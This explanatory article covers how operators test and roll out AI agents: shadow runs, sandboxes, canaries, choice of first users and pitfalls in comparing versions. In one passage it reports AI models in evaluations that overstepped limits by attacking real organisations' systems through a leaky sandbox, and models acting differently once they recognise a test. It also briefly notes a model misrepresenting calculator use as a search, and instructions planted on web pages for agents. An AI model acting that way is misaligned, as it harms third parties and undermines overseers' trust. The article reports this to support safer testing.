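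| Simulated tools | Recorded or invented | Another program invents the results | None |
| Sandbox | Usually invented | Real, but connected to test systems | Confined to the sandbox |
| Canary | Live | Real | Real, for a small share of customers |

Operators often combine shadow mode and dry runs. For instance, an agent in shadow mode needs a dry run or simulated tools for every action that would change something.

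The names for these methods vary. GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, a guide to agent workflows, distinguishes "staged" mode, which shows what the agent would do, from "shadow evaluation", which tests whether its real write operations work on a safe target outside production. In the table's terms, these are a dry run and a sandbox. An operator may need both. A dry run might show the hypothetical shop's agent proposing a sensible £30 refund, but only a sandbox would show that the refund tool interprets "30" as 30 pence.

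In medicine, shadow mode is called a silent trial. *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025) defines this as integrating an AI system into the systems it will work with, without affecting patients' care. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such studies from 2015 to 2025. Their terms and descriptions varied widely, and the review found no formal guidelines for running silent trials.

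### A shadow run, step by step

Suppose the shop wants to try a new version of its complaints agent. It sends the new version a copy of each complaint while the old version handles the real one. The tool gateway lets the new version look up orders, but it intercepts and logs any call that would change something, such as a refund or an email. The shop then compares the logged calls with what the old version did, or asks staff to grade a sample.

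When the gateway intercepts a call, it has to return a response. If it returns an error, the agent may retry or look for another way to pay. If it reports success, the agent carries on, but the shop never sees how the agent handles a failed payment.

Real data can mislead the agent too. If the old version has already refunded a customer by the time the new version opens the order, the new version may conclude that the shop owes nothing. The shop should therefore show the new version the records as they were when the complaint arrived.

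Shadow mode can test an agent on many more tasks than a canary can. A 5% canary gets 500 complaints a day, but a shadow version can get all 10,000 without putting any customer at risk. The shop needed 300,000 tasks without harm to bring its limit on rare harms down to one in 100,000, which would take 30 days in shadow mode instead of 600 with the canary. However, somebody would have to check the shadow agent's proposals for harm, and the shop would have to pay to run two agents.

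Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* describes how a candidate model processes the same live inputs as the production model while software compares their outputs. By 2025, more than 75% of the company's critical online uses of machine learning included such a test. The automatic version mainly looks for shifts in the predictions, and teams with complicated business rules can add their own checks. A model that passes then gets a small share of real traffic, with automatic rollback. AWS's *Shadow tests* describes a similar service for cloud customers, which compares a new model, or a change to the software or machine a model runs on, with the version in use.

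Uber says it is now extending its safety practices to agents. Agents are harder to compare than prediction models, which give one output for each input, because an agent takes a series of actions that depend on the results of earlier ones.

### What happened in real trials

Companies used shadow mode for customer support before the current generation of agents. *Shadow mode deployments* (2020) describes classifiers that decided when to send customers an automated answer. In shadow mode, the system withheld the answers while staff graded a sample of the classifiers' decisions. Within days, the team knew the classifiers' precision and recall on live data and could turn them on or retrain them.

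*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports on a program that checks the output of a live agent system. On its first day in shadow mode, it mistook a repeated star-rating field for filler text, an error it would have repeated daily. The developers fixed it that day, and the checker then raised no alarms for 26 days. This suggests that the checker wouldn't disturb normal work, but it doesn't show whether the checker would catch a real fault, which the team tested separately offline.

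A hospital trial shows why tests on old records aren't enough. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a group of language-model agents to find side effects of cancer immunotherapy in doctors' notes. On old notes, the system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1, was 0.92 for detecting current side effects. When the team ran it silently for three months on 884 new notes, it scored 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones. The labels weren't exactly the same in both tests, but all the comparable scores on the old notes were above 0.9. The new notes used different templates and described a wider range of cases.

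Offline tests can also understate how often staff will accept an agent's suggestions. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent trained on logs of support staff at the company T-Tech. In offline tests, its next action matched the logged one about 65% of the time. When T-Tech then let it suggest actions to staff, they accepted 85% to 92% of its suggestions for three common types of action, such as transferring a chat, but only 51% of its suggested messages to customers.

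The two sets of figures cover different mixes of actions, but scoring the agent by strict match with the log probably underrates it, because a case can have several good solutions. Staff rejected 9,370 suggestions, and the team estimates that 37% of those rejections reflected personal preference or involved optional steps.

After launch, the system completed 45% of sessions without staff, and staff time per customer fell by 39% compared with fully human support. Quality did not change significantly. However, T-Tech's system carries out important actions only when a second model rates them likely enough to be right, and hands the rest to staff, so these results don't show that a 65% match is good enough for an agent to work alone.

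### Agreement and correctness

An agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the old version gives the same answer when rerun on the same input. In *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM*, Wang (2026) tested a small model that decides whether to offer a home-care shift to a particular caregiver. The small model matched 91.3% of 880 recorded decisions. But when Wang reran the live model on 150 of its recorded prompts, it gave the same answer only 72.7% of the time. A team that saw 73% agreement might therefore reject a new version that differed from the old one no more than the old one's answers vary between runs.

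Wang also asked a professional scheduler to judge the 77 disagreements without knowing which model had made which decision. The scheduler preferred the new model's answer in 48 cases and the old one's in 29. But the new model approved an estimated 27% of the caregivers the scheduler would have rejected, compared with 20% for the old one. The new model was more accurate overall because it rejected far fewer suitable caregivers. Whether that makes it the better choice depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, which an agreement rate doesn't measure. These results rely on one scheduler and recorded cases, and Wang says the true test would be a live A/B test.

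People's decisions aren't always a good standard either. Ramp's *How To Build Agents Users Can Trust* describes an agent for approving business expenses that made suggestions at first and later acted alone. It now handles more than 65% of approvals at Ramp itself. The developers found that finance teams often approved reasonable expenses that broke the written policy. An agent that copied these teams would have been too lenient, and a better agent may agree with them less often. The developers wrote their own set of correct answers instead.

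### When the agent leaves the recorded path

Each of Wang's decisions stands alone, but an agent's task usually has several steps. Suppose someone on the shop's staff asked a customer for a photo of a broken lamp, received it and refunded £30. Given the same complaint, the new agent offers a replacement. The customer never received that offer, so the shop can't tell how they would have answered or how the rest of the task would have gone.

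If the agent matches the record with probability a at each step, the chance that it stays on the recorded path for n steps is aⁿ. With 95% agreement and ten steps, that is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, or 60%.

| Agreement per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |

Ten steps is a realistic length for an agent run. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) found that 68% of the production agents studied take at most ten steps before a person intervenes.

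The formula assumes that the agent is equally likely to depart from the record at every step. About a quarter of the ten-step tasks that depart from the record would then do so in the first two steps. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that 60% of the divergence between runs happened in the first two steps. If the shop's agent behaved like that, the shop would lose many of its comparisons almost at the start.

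Runs that departed from a reference sequence of tool calls were also nearly three times more likely to fail. The agent therefore probably performs worse, on average, on tasks where it departs from the recorded steps. If the shop scores only the tasks where the agent follows those steps, it will overrate the agent.

The shop could instead return the agent to the recorded path after every mismatch and ask for its next action. This scores each step, but the agent never has to deal with the results of its own mistakes. T-Tech's trial avoided this problem because staff accepted or corrected each important action and the agent continued from the real result. But the trial needed staff to supervise it, and the accepted actions had real effects.

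Shadow mode also can't show how people would react to the agent. If the new version stopped asking for photos, dishonest customers might notice and claim for lamps that weren't broken. They can't notice in a shadow run because they never receive the new version's replies.

Staff may also react to a system's suggestions. After the silent trial, Gallifant and colleagues ran a randomised study in which 17 research staff reviewed notes with and without the system's suggestions. The suggestions cut the median time per note from 428 seconds to 242 and made the reviewers agree with each other much more. The researchers warn that reviewers may have anchored on the suggestions and could overlook the system's errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly treats shadow mode as a passive test to run before a small canary or an A/B test, in which the new version acts.

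### Simulating what happens next

A simulation can continue past the end of the record. OpenAI first tried a simple form of this with chat. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's reply and had a new model write one. They counted various kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies, used the counts as forecasts, and checked them against what happened after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

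OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) examined 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. The simulation's median error was a factor of 1.5. But for GPT-5.4, assuming no change worked about as well overall, and the simulation was closer in only 11 of 20 categories.

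The simulation's least accurate prediction for GPT-5.4 was how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. This behaviour was 21 times more common after release than predicted. The largest errors came mostly from differences between the test setup and production, not from changes in what users asked. OpenAI also says the method can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

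These tests covered one reply at a time. To simulate agents, the team used 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff and had a language model simulate the tool results. Another model tried to tell the real sessions from the simulated ones. At first, it mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. The team then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

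That is a big improvement, but the judge and the simulator were both based on GPT-5.4, so they may miss the same errors. A realistic result can also be wrong, as when a simulated payment company reports success where the real one would refuse the payment. Williams and colleagues note that the original session helps less when the new model takes a very different path, which is when the operator most needs a simulation.

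A sandbox avoids invented tool results but lacks the variety of live inputs. In simulated robot experiments, Qin and colleagues found that shadow mode and a sandbox caught different faults. On average, each shadow-mode run found 8 cases of unstable retries and 17 of changed policy-related behaviour that the sandbox missed. The sandbox alone caught every case in which a new version was worse at recovering from faults.

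### Keeping the test separate from the real world

All of these methods depend on the agent being unable to affect real systems. Telling the agent that it is in a simulation doesn't enforce this, just as writing a refund limit in a prompt doesn't enforce the limit. It may even make harm more likely, because an agent that treats its surroundings as fake has less reason to hold back.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found in its own safety testing that a test meant to be isolated can reach real systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In all four, the instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a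 misconfiguration had left the connection open. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the misconfiguration behind the first three to an outside company's test environment, and distinguishes them from an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given a Claude model internet access.

One model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. Another stopped once it realised that the systems were real. A third, Claude Mythos 5, kept describing its surroundings as a simulation despite strong evidence that they weren't. Anthropic considers the models' behaviour reckless and their reasoning biased, but believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

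No one noticed the incidents at the time, either. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts of old tests. That search missed some transcripts, so the fourth incident, from January 2026, was not discovered until August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

Anthropic then recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Two newer models took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5, but still at rates the company found concerning. Anthropic is cautious about applying this result to the real world, because models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

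The shop should therefore block all network connections from its sandbox except those the test needs, and give the agent credentials that the real payment company will reject. Before each run, a program inside the sandbox should try to open a harmless connection to the internet. If the connection succeeds, the shop should cancel the run before the agent starts.

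## Who gets a new version first, and whom do they fail to represent?

An operator eventually has to let the new version act on real people. The 0.06% limit on the rate of harm, based on 5,000 complaints handled without harm, assumed that the canary's customers resemble everybody else. Operators often pick their first users for reasons other than representativeness, such as patience or willingness to report problems, and the choice affects which faults can show up.

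### Five common first groups

| First group | Whom this choice protects | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | Paying customers | Mistakes that only outsiders make |
| Opt-in testers | People who never agreed to the risk | Trouble among people who don't volunteer |
| A small region | Everyone elsewhere | Other languages and laws, heavy load |
| Low-value accounts | The largest customers | Large orders, complicated accounts |
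| A random sample | Everyone outside the sample | Faults in groups too rare to appear in it |

Employees are the most convenient group. Microsoft's *Windows 10 Quality approach for a complex ecosystem* (2018) describes how staff who work on Windows run the latest internal version on their own computers and follow up on any faults they find. But employees know too much to represent customers well. If the hypothetical shop tries its complaints agent on staff, they will write something like "one of two lamps broken, photo attached", while a customer may write only "it came smashed".

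A region can be unrepresentative even if everyone in it gets the new version. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) warns that testing a feature in a couple of cities and then releasing it to every city may harm users whom the test barely included. According to Google, most performance faults appear only under heavy load, which a region with little traffic may never produce.

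Operators have good reasons to begin with low-risk accounts. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) includes a marking scheme that gives credit to rollout plans that start with test accounts, IT staff and low-risk departments. A plan loses 35 points out of 100 if it puts a high-impact group first without justification.

The safest group to start with is often the least informative, because the simple accounts and healthy machines that make it safe also make faults rarer. In 2018 Microsoft offered Windows updates first to devices that its data suggested would have a good experience, and had begun using a machine-learning model to choose them. This protects the owners of the other devices, but a rollout that starts this way will probably look healthy even if the update would fail on many of the machines left out. A safe group is still a sensible place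 to start, because it can reveal a version that crashes for everyone.

### How much testers differ from other users

Volunteers for early versions of software tend to be enthusiasts. Mozilla's *Pocket Guide* describes the beta version of its Firefox browser as intended for developers and early adopters. Mujahid, Costa and Castelluccio (2024), in *Predicting the Impact of Crashes Across Release Channels*, note that people who run Nightly, an even earlier version, usually have more powerful machines than the average user. They describe a fault in both test versions that made Firefox stop responding, but affected so few testers that Mozilla overlooked it until the public release.

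The most detailed comparison, *A large-scale comparative study of beta testers and standard users* (Stavova, Ukrop and colleagues, 2018), is more reassuring. It covered about 77,000 beta testers' devices and 499,000 ordinary users' devices, all running security software from ESET. The testers had much the same hardware as ordinary users and rated their own computer skills only slightly higher, at 4.5 against 4.2 on a six-point scale. The two groups differed more in where they lived. Iran accounted for 16% of ordinary users but 3% of testers, and only three countries were among the ten most common in both groups.

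The researchers concluded that the testers represented ordinary users reasonably well, because no large group was missing. That seems fair for hardware faults but less so for translation faults, particularly because the study covered only English-language installations. ESET has over 100 million users and accepts any volunteer, and the researchers doubt a smaller company would get such a good cross-section.

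### Correcting for the wrong mix

If a team knows how its testers differ from its users, it can adjust for the difference. Suppose 90% of the shop's testers are experts who know how to put a complaint, and the agent fails on 1% of their tasks. The other 10% are novices, and it fails on 8% of theirs. The failure rate in the test is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 8% = 1.7%.

If 70% of the shop's customers are novices, the rate after a full release will be

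0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 8% = 5.9%.

At 10,000 complaints a day, the shop would expect 170 failures and get 590, even though neither group's failure rate has changed since the test.

Reweighting corrects the average but can't add information. If the test covers 500 complaints, only 50 come from novices, so the 8% is based on four failures. That is compatible with a true rate among novices of about 2% to 19%, which puts the overall rate between 2% and 14%. The correction also assumes that novices who volunteered resemble novices who didn't. Mozilla had this problem when fewer than 3% of the Firefox users it asked agreed to share performance data. To look for differences between users who agreed and those who didn't, it had to rely on the few details that Firefox sent from everybody, such as the operating system.

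Weighting can't correct for a group that is missing from the test. Without novices, the shop has a failure rate for 30% of its customers and no data on the other 70%, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.3%, if no novice fails, to 70.3%, if every novice does.

A formula for undiscovered defects has the same limitation. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, estimate the chance that the next report concerns a new defect by dividing the number of defects reported exactly once by the total number of reports. Many one-off reports suggest that many more defects remain to be found. If the shop has 200 reports and 12 of its known defects appear in only one report each, the chance is about 12/200, or 6%.

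The estimate is too high on average, which is the safer direction, but in a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, it fell below the true figure 47% of the time. The estimate also depends on the reports coming from a random sample of users. If only experts file reports, the 6% applies only to experts.

Attackers are usually absent early on. Published figures on when they arrive are hard to find, so this is an inference from their incentives. An employee who tricks the refund agent risks being sacked, and a fraudster has little reason to study an agent that handles 5% of complaints. Once it handles all of them, a wording that extracts an undeserved refund is worth much more, and people can share it. Even if a few attackers appeared in the canary, the shop couldn't reweight their failure rate as it does for novices, because attackers repeat whatever works. It would do better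 to pay people to attack the agent before each expansion.

Limiting a release to trusted users doesn't always keep attackers out, either. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) points out that agents that browse the web work in environments controlled by third parties. Anyone can put instructions for an agent on a web page, and an employee's agent may read them on its first day of use.

### The Windows update that deleted files

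Sometimes a test includes the right people, but the operator misses what they report. Microsoft released its October 2018 update to Windows 10 on 2 October and paused it two days into the rollout, after people reported that their files had disappeared.

Microsoft's *Updated version of Windows 10 October 2018 Update released to Windows Insiders* (2018) explains the cause. Windows lets people move standard folders, such as Documents, to another location. After the previous update, some people who had done this complained of an extra, empty copy of the folder, so Microsoft wrote code to remove it. Combined with another change, the code deleted the original folder even if it still had files in it.

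Microsoft said 0.01% of installations lost files. At that point, only people who had clicked on "check for updates" had the new version. Windows 10 ran on more than 700 million devices, so the same rate across all of them would have meant lost files on about 70,000. The number might have been smaller, since people who look for updates are probably also more likely to have moved their folders.

Members of Windows Insider, Microsoft's public testing programme, had already reported the fault through the Feedback Hub app. Fortune (2018), citing Engadget, reported that the issue wasn't flagged because it seemed to affect only a few users. According to TechCentral.ie, several testers had logged lost data, but too few others had "upvoted" their reports. Microsoft doesn't explain in its own account what happened to the reports. It did add a severity rating to Feedback Hub so that it could monitor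 the most serious problems "even when feedback volume is low".

Counting votes works badly here because a serious fault can affect very few testers. A fault that affects 0.01% of installations should appear about once among 10,000 testers, and a team needs about 30,000 testers for a 95% chance of seeing it. A minor annoyance that affects 5% of testers will produce 500 times as many reports. A single credible report of deleted files should be enough to pause a release, however few people agree with it.

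bit-tech's *Windows 10 October 2018 Update fixed, Microsoft claims* criticises Microsoft for skipping its usual final test ring. The release notes from Microsoft (2018) show that this ring received the update on the same day as the public. One more ring might not have made much difference, though, because testers had already found the fault. A columnist at The Register (2018) had also argued that Insiders didn't represent Microsoft's core business customers. That may well be true, but a more representative group would have sent its reports to the same Feedback Hub.

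Microsoft resumed the rollout on 13 November. It again began with people who looked for the update, but expanded more slowly and blocked the update on devices with known problems (Microsoft, *Resuming the rollout of the Windows 10 October 2018 Update*, 2018).

### Early adopters of AI agents

AI companies often begin with staff and volunteers too, and recent usage data show that such people can differ greatly from later users, most clearly in their tasks. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), an analysis of 177,000 tools that agents can call, found that 67% were for software development and IT. Anthropic (2026) describes a similar pattern in its chatbot Claude, where early adopters favour a few valuable uses such as coding, and later ones use it for a much wider range of tasks, including checking sports scores.

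The mix of tasks can change within months. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writing and data analysis grew from about 10% of sessions in October 2025 to 20% in April 2026. A canary run on October's users would have included about half the share of this work that the agent handled in April.

Results also vary with users' skill. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Claude rated each user's grasp of the task and judged whether the session had succeeded, with hard evidence such as passing tests. Novices' sessions met this standard 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of novices' sessions ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

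If novices succeed in 15% of sessions and other users in 30%, a test group with 10% novices would succeed in 28.5% of sessions, and a population with 70% novices in 19.5%. These figures need some caution because Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, and a successful session may make the user look more expert. Many sessions without hard evidence of success also succeeded at least partly.

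Supervision of agents differs most between AI companies' own staff and everyone else. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examined a week of activity in Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work. During that week, 89.3% of the OpenAI staff using Codex ran at least two agents at once, compared with 32.6% of users at other organisations and 36.1% of individuals. Nearly 29% of the staff ran five or more at once. The researchers, most of whom work at OpenAI, say the company's usage is not representative of a typical organisation today.

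Experience also changes how people supervise a single agent. According to The Decoder, new users of Claude Code let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, at a rate of 9% compared with 5% for new users. As they gain experience, users seem to move from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

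Early adopters can make an agent look better or worse than it will be for later users. They give clearer instructions and recover from more of its mistakes, which hides faults that novices will meet. But they also give it longer tasks and more freedom. In Claude Code, an expert's instruction typically sets off 12 actions, compared with five for a novice's, so a fault that appears only late in a long task may show up sooner among experts. An operator can't simply add a safety margin to an early result, because it may not know whether the result is too favorable or too unfavorable.

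Anthropic found that people who had joined at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 4 percentage points more often than newer users, after allowing for differences in task, model and country. They may have learned from experience, or been more capable from the start. People who got poor results may also have left, and the data include only those who stayed. A test group of long-standing customers also leaves out the people who quit.

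### Choosing a better first group

The shop can avoid much of this by sorting customers into risk groups and choosing at random within each one, so that neither enthusiasm nor an employee's judgement decides who takes part. The groups might be first-time customers, regular customers and those with orders over £500. Staff can still protect the customers with expensive orders by checking the agent's replies to them.

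A canary needs quotas for rare groups. Suppose 1% of complaints, or 100 a day, are in Welsh. A 5% canary would receive five of them a day and take 60 days to collect 300, enough to put an upper limit of 1% on their failure rate if none failed. If the shop sends half of all Welsh complaints to the new version, it needs only six days, but it then has to weight them back to 1% of the total when it calculates the overall failure rate. Welsh speakers would also bear ten times the usual share of the risk, which is a good reason to lower the agent's refund limit for their complaints.

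A team has to know which groups are missing before it can set a quota. Mozilla surveyed its volunteer Firefox 4 testers partly to find out whom it still needed to recruit. More than 30,000 of them, about 7%, replied, so the survey covered only the volunteers who chose to answer.

Each ring then needs a fresh check, because passing with one group is weak evidence about the next. KL and colleagues describe how Meta repeats its health checks at every phase of a rollout. For the shop, the control should come from the same ring as the canary. If the new version of the agent fails on 1% of complaints from staff and 5.9% from customers, the customers may be harder to serve, and the old version might fail on 6% of their complaints too. Comparing the new version's results across rings would make it look as if the agent had broken when the rollout reached customers.

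## What distorts a comparison between the new version and the old?

Even if the shop picks both groups at random from the same ring, so that the new and old versions start with similar customers, the comparison can go wrong. Records may go missing from one group, people may treat an agent differently once they are used to it, and one group's version may affect the other group's results.

### Missing customers

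A sample ratio mismatch is a split between test groups that differs from the planned split by more than chance explains. Say the shop plans an even split, and after about ten days its logs contain 100,000 customers with one complaint each, 50,600 for the old version and 49,400 for the new one. A chi-squared test takes the difference between each count and the expected 50,000, squares it, divides by 50,000 and adds the results:

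χ² = 600² / 50,000 + 600² / 50,000 = 7.2 + 7.2 = 14.4

If assignment and logging worked properly, chance would produce a gap at least this large only about 15 times in 100,000 (a p-value of about 0.00015). The same percentages among 1,000 customers, 506 against 494, would not be unusual, so the shop needs to consider the number of customers as well as the percentages.

*Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in Online Controlled Experiments* (Fabijan et al., 2019) compares a mismatch to a fever, because many different faults can cause one. Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* reports mismatches in about 6% of the company's tests. LinkedIn used to have them in about 10% of tests that analysed only users who met some condition. Microsoft now hides a test's results from the team if the mismatch check gives a p-value below 0.0005, so the shop's test would fail.

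Users missing from the data are often the ones the change affected most. lukasvermeer.nl's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a test that split visitors evenly but recorded 9,463 on the old page and 7,681 on the new one. The new page took about five seconds longer to load, which affected the tracking. Among recorded visitors, 2.51% converted (bought something, for example) on the new page and 2.48% on the old one. If the missing visitors gave up waiting, the new page's true rate was 2.04%, about 18% lower than the old page's.

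Missing users can also make an improvement look like a failure. When the news site MSN increased the number of cards in a carousel from 12 to 16, some people used the longer carousel so much that a filter mistook them for bots and removed them from the analysis. As a result, engagement appeared to fall. Once Microsoft fixed the problem, the analysis showed an increase.

AI agents can lose records in their own ways. A run may reach its time limit before the agent writes its log entry, or a customer may leave while the agent is still working. Suppose the shop's new version thinks for longer and 1,200 of its runs time out unlogged, which would explain the gap between 50,600 and 49,400. The old version failed 2% of its complaints. The new one failed 1.5% of those in the log, or 741. If all the missing runs failed too, its real failure rate is

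(741 + 1,200) / 50,600 ≈ 3.8%.

If none of them failed, the failure rate is just under 1.5%. The new version could therefore be better than the old one or almost twice as bad. According to lukasvermeer.nl, such bounds are often too wide to help, but here the shop can guess that the true rate is closer to the upper bound, because a run that times out has probably failed.

A mismatch is much harder to detect in a small canary. If the new version handled 5% of complaints and lost the same share of its runs, the shop would need about six weeks to reach Microsoft's threshold, compared with eight or nine days for an even split. The shop would do better to record each assignment before the agent starts and then count the runs that never finished. *Addressing Hidden Imperfections in Online Experimentation* (2022) recommends checking the ratio when the system assigns users, when the assignment reaches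 their device, and when they get to the part of the product under test. The feature-flag vendor LaunchDarkly also applies the check to gradual rollouts, according to *Sample ratio mismatch* in its documentation.

The shop can also create a mismatch during analysis. If it compares only complaints in which the agent offered a refund, and the new version offers refunds less readily, the two groups will contain different kinds of complaint. Any filter should use something that was settled before the versions could differ, such as the type of product.

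### Averages over different things

A single metric can have the same problem even when the groups are the right size. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes a test in which links on MSN's home page opened in a new tab. The home page's average loading time rose by 8.32%, although the change hadn't slowed the page. People with the old version returned to the home page with the back button, which reloaded it quickly from the browser's cache. People with the new version didn't need to, so their average lacked those fast loads.

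The average time per tool call can mislead in the same way when comparing versions of an agent. Suppose the old version makes four one-second lookups and one six-second payment request, an average of two seconds per call. The new version makes only one lookup and the same payment request, so its average is 3.5 seconds, but it finishes the task in seven seconds instead of ten. The shop should measure time per task.

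Success rates can also mislead. When MSN moved a block of links higher up its page, clicks rose by 74% but the number of displays rose by 200%, so the share of displays that led to a click fell by 40%. If people give a new agent more tasks than the old one, its success rate can likewise fall while it solves more problems. Dmitriev and colleagues recommend always showing both counts next to the ratio.

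### Week one and month three

People may try a new agent out of curiosity and then lose interest. They may also trust it more with time and check it less. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among an agent's requests for approval. They blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published the result to support replacing most such requests with an automatic check, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. The decline happened within single sessions, so it doesn't show how quickly people stop checking over months. It does suggest that an operator shouldn't expect people to stay as vigilant as they were on the first day.

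Suppose the shop's agent drafts replies that staff check before sending. The old version makes a mistake in 3% of drafts, and staff catch half of them, so 1.5% of replies go out with a mistake. The new version makes a mistake in 4% of drafts. Staff are wary of it in the first week and catch three quarters of its mistakes, so only 1% of replies go out with one. By the ninth week they catch half, as they do with the old version, and the rate rises to 2%. The new version looks a third better than the old in the first week and a third worse by the ninth, though only the staff's checking has changed in that time.

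The shop can look for this with cohort curves. It groups staff by when they started using the new version and follows each group separately:

| Staff who started in | Week 1 | Week 5 | Week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 1.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| July | 1.0% | 1.5% | |
| August | 1.0% | | |

The rate here depends on how long staff have used the agent. If it had instead risen for all three groups in August, the shop would suspect another cause, such as a surge in difficult complaints. An overall average would hide the pattern because new staff keep joining. If the groups were the same size, the latest figures would average 1.5%, the same as the old version.

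Users may also give an agent harder work as they get used to it, which can raise its failure rate even if the agent hasn't become worse. In its study of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic estimates that the value of a typical task rose by about 25% in seven months. The group of users changed and the product improved over that period, so it's unclear how much of the rise, if any, came from users growing to trust the agent.

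### Keeping some people on the old version

A holdback group is a small random group that stays on the old version after everyone else has moved to the new one. It lets an operator measure effects that take months to appear. The music service Pandora ran a test on this principle from June 2014 to April 2016. It kept 10% of listeners on its usual advertising schedule and gave nine other groups, each with 1% of listeners, between three and twelve advertisements an hour. A hash of the user ID kept each listener in the same group throughout.

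*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that Pandora listeners were three times as sensitive to the number of advertisements over 21 months as a month-long test would have shown. In a later Pandora experiment, which covered more than seven million users for 18 months, the effect on listening took more than a year to settle, while the effect on paid subscriptions settled in under six months (*Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*). The right length for a test therefore depends on what the operator is measuring.

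Most short tests point in the right direction. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, who agreed that effects often change in size over time but rarely switch between good and bad. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the two-week results would have led to the same launch decision as the two-month results. At Pinterest, a test of badging (marking an app to show that something new is waiting) raised the number of daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% in the long run.

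The exceptions include changes to the quality of content. Facebook stopped applying some of its quality measures, including one against clickbait, to a random group of users. After a month, the group was more active by most metrics, but after two years it was less active than other users. An agent that writes pleasing but unreliable answers might follow the same course. The experts' experience comes mainly from websites and apps, so it's weaker evidence about agents that people supervise. Sigerson and colleagues also say that systematic public evidence is scarce, because platforms usually reserve long tests for their most important changes.

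If the new version is better, customers in the holdback group go without it for months. Engineers also have to maintain both versions, and the supplier may withdraw the old model before the test ends. The new version rarely stays the same for six months. If the shop updates its prompt every week, comparing it with the holdback group measures the combined effect of all those updates, and the shop can't tell which one helped. The holdback group should still get fixes for dangerous faults, even though they make the comparison less reliable.

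### When one group affects the other

Interference means that one test group's treatment changes the other group's outcomes. Support queues are a good example. Suppose 95 complaints an hour go to the shop's staff, who can handle 100. A simple queueing formula, which treats the staff as a single server with random arrivals and handling times, gives the average time until a complaint is resolved:

1 / (100 − 95) = 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes.

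The old version only sorts complaints for the staff. The new version resolves a fifth of its complaints almost instantly and passes on the rest. If the shop gives it half of all complaints, the staff receive 85.5 an hour, and the average for complaints that reach them falls to 4.1 minutes in both groups:

| | Complaints to staff per hour | Average time, old version | Average time, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
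| Before the test | 95 | 12 minutes | |
| During the test | 85.5 | 4.1 minutes | 3.3 minutes |
| After full release | 76 | | 2 minutes |

The new version's averages include the complaints it resolves itself. During the test, customers of both versions share a queue, so the old version's customers get most of the benefit too. The test therefore shows a gain of less than a minute, although full release saves ten minutes.

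T-Tech's support agent had a similar arrangement. Borovkov and colleagues assigned customers to versions at random, but the same staff took over difficult cases from both groups. This kept staffing equal, though a shorter queue would have helped both groups, so the staff time per customer they report is a safer measure than waiting time would have been.

Interference can hide harm too. If a new coding agent sends shared reviewers twice as many changes, teams using the old version also wait longer for reviews, and the two groups may look equally slow.

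In a marketplace, interference can exaggerate an effect. If Airbnb raises its fee on some homes, guests may book similar homes with lower fees instead. The first group loses bookings and the second gains them, so the gap between them is wider than the loss Airbnb would see if it raised the fee everywhere. To measure the exaggeration, Airbnb grouped homes that appealed to the same guests into clusters. In a quarter of the clusters it assigned fees home by home, and in the rest it assigned one fee to each cluster.

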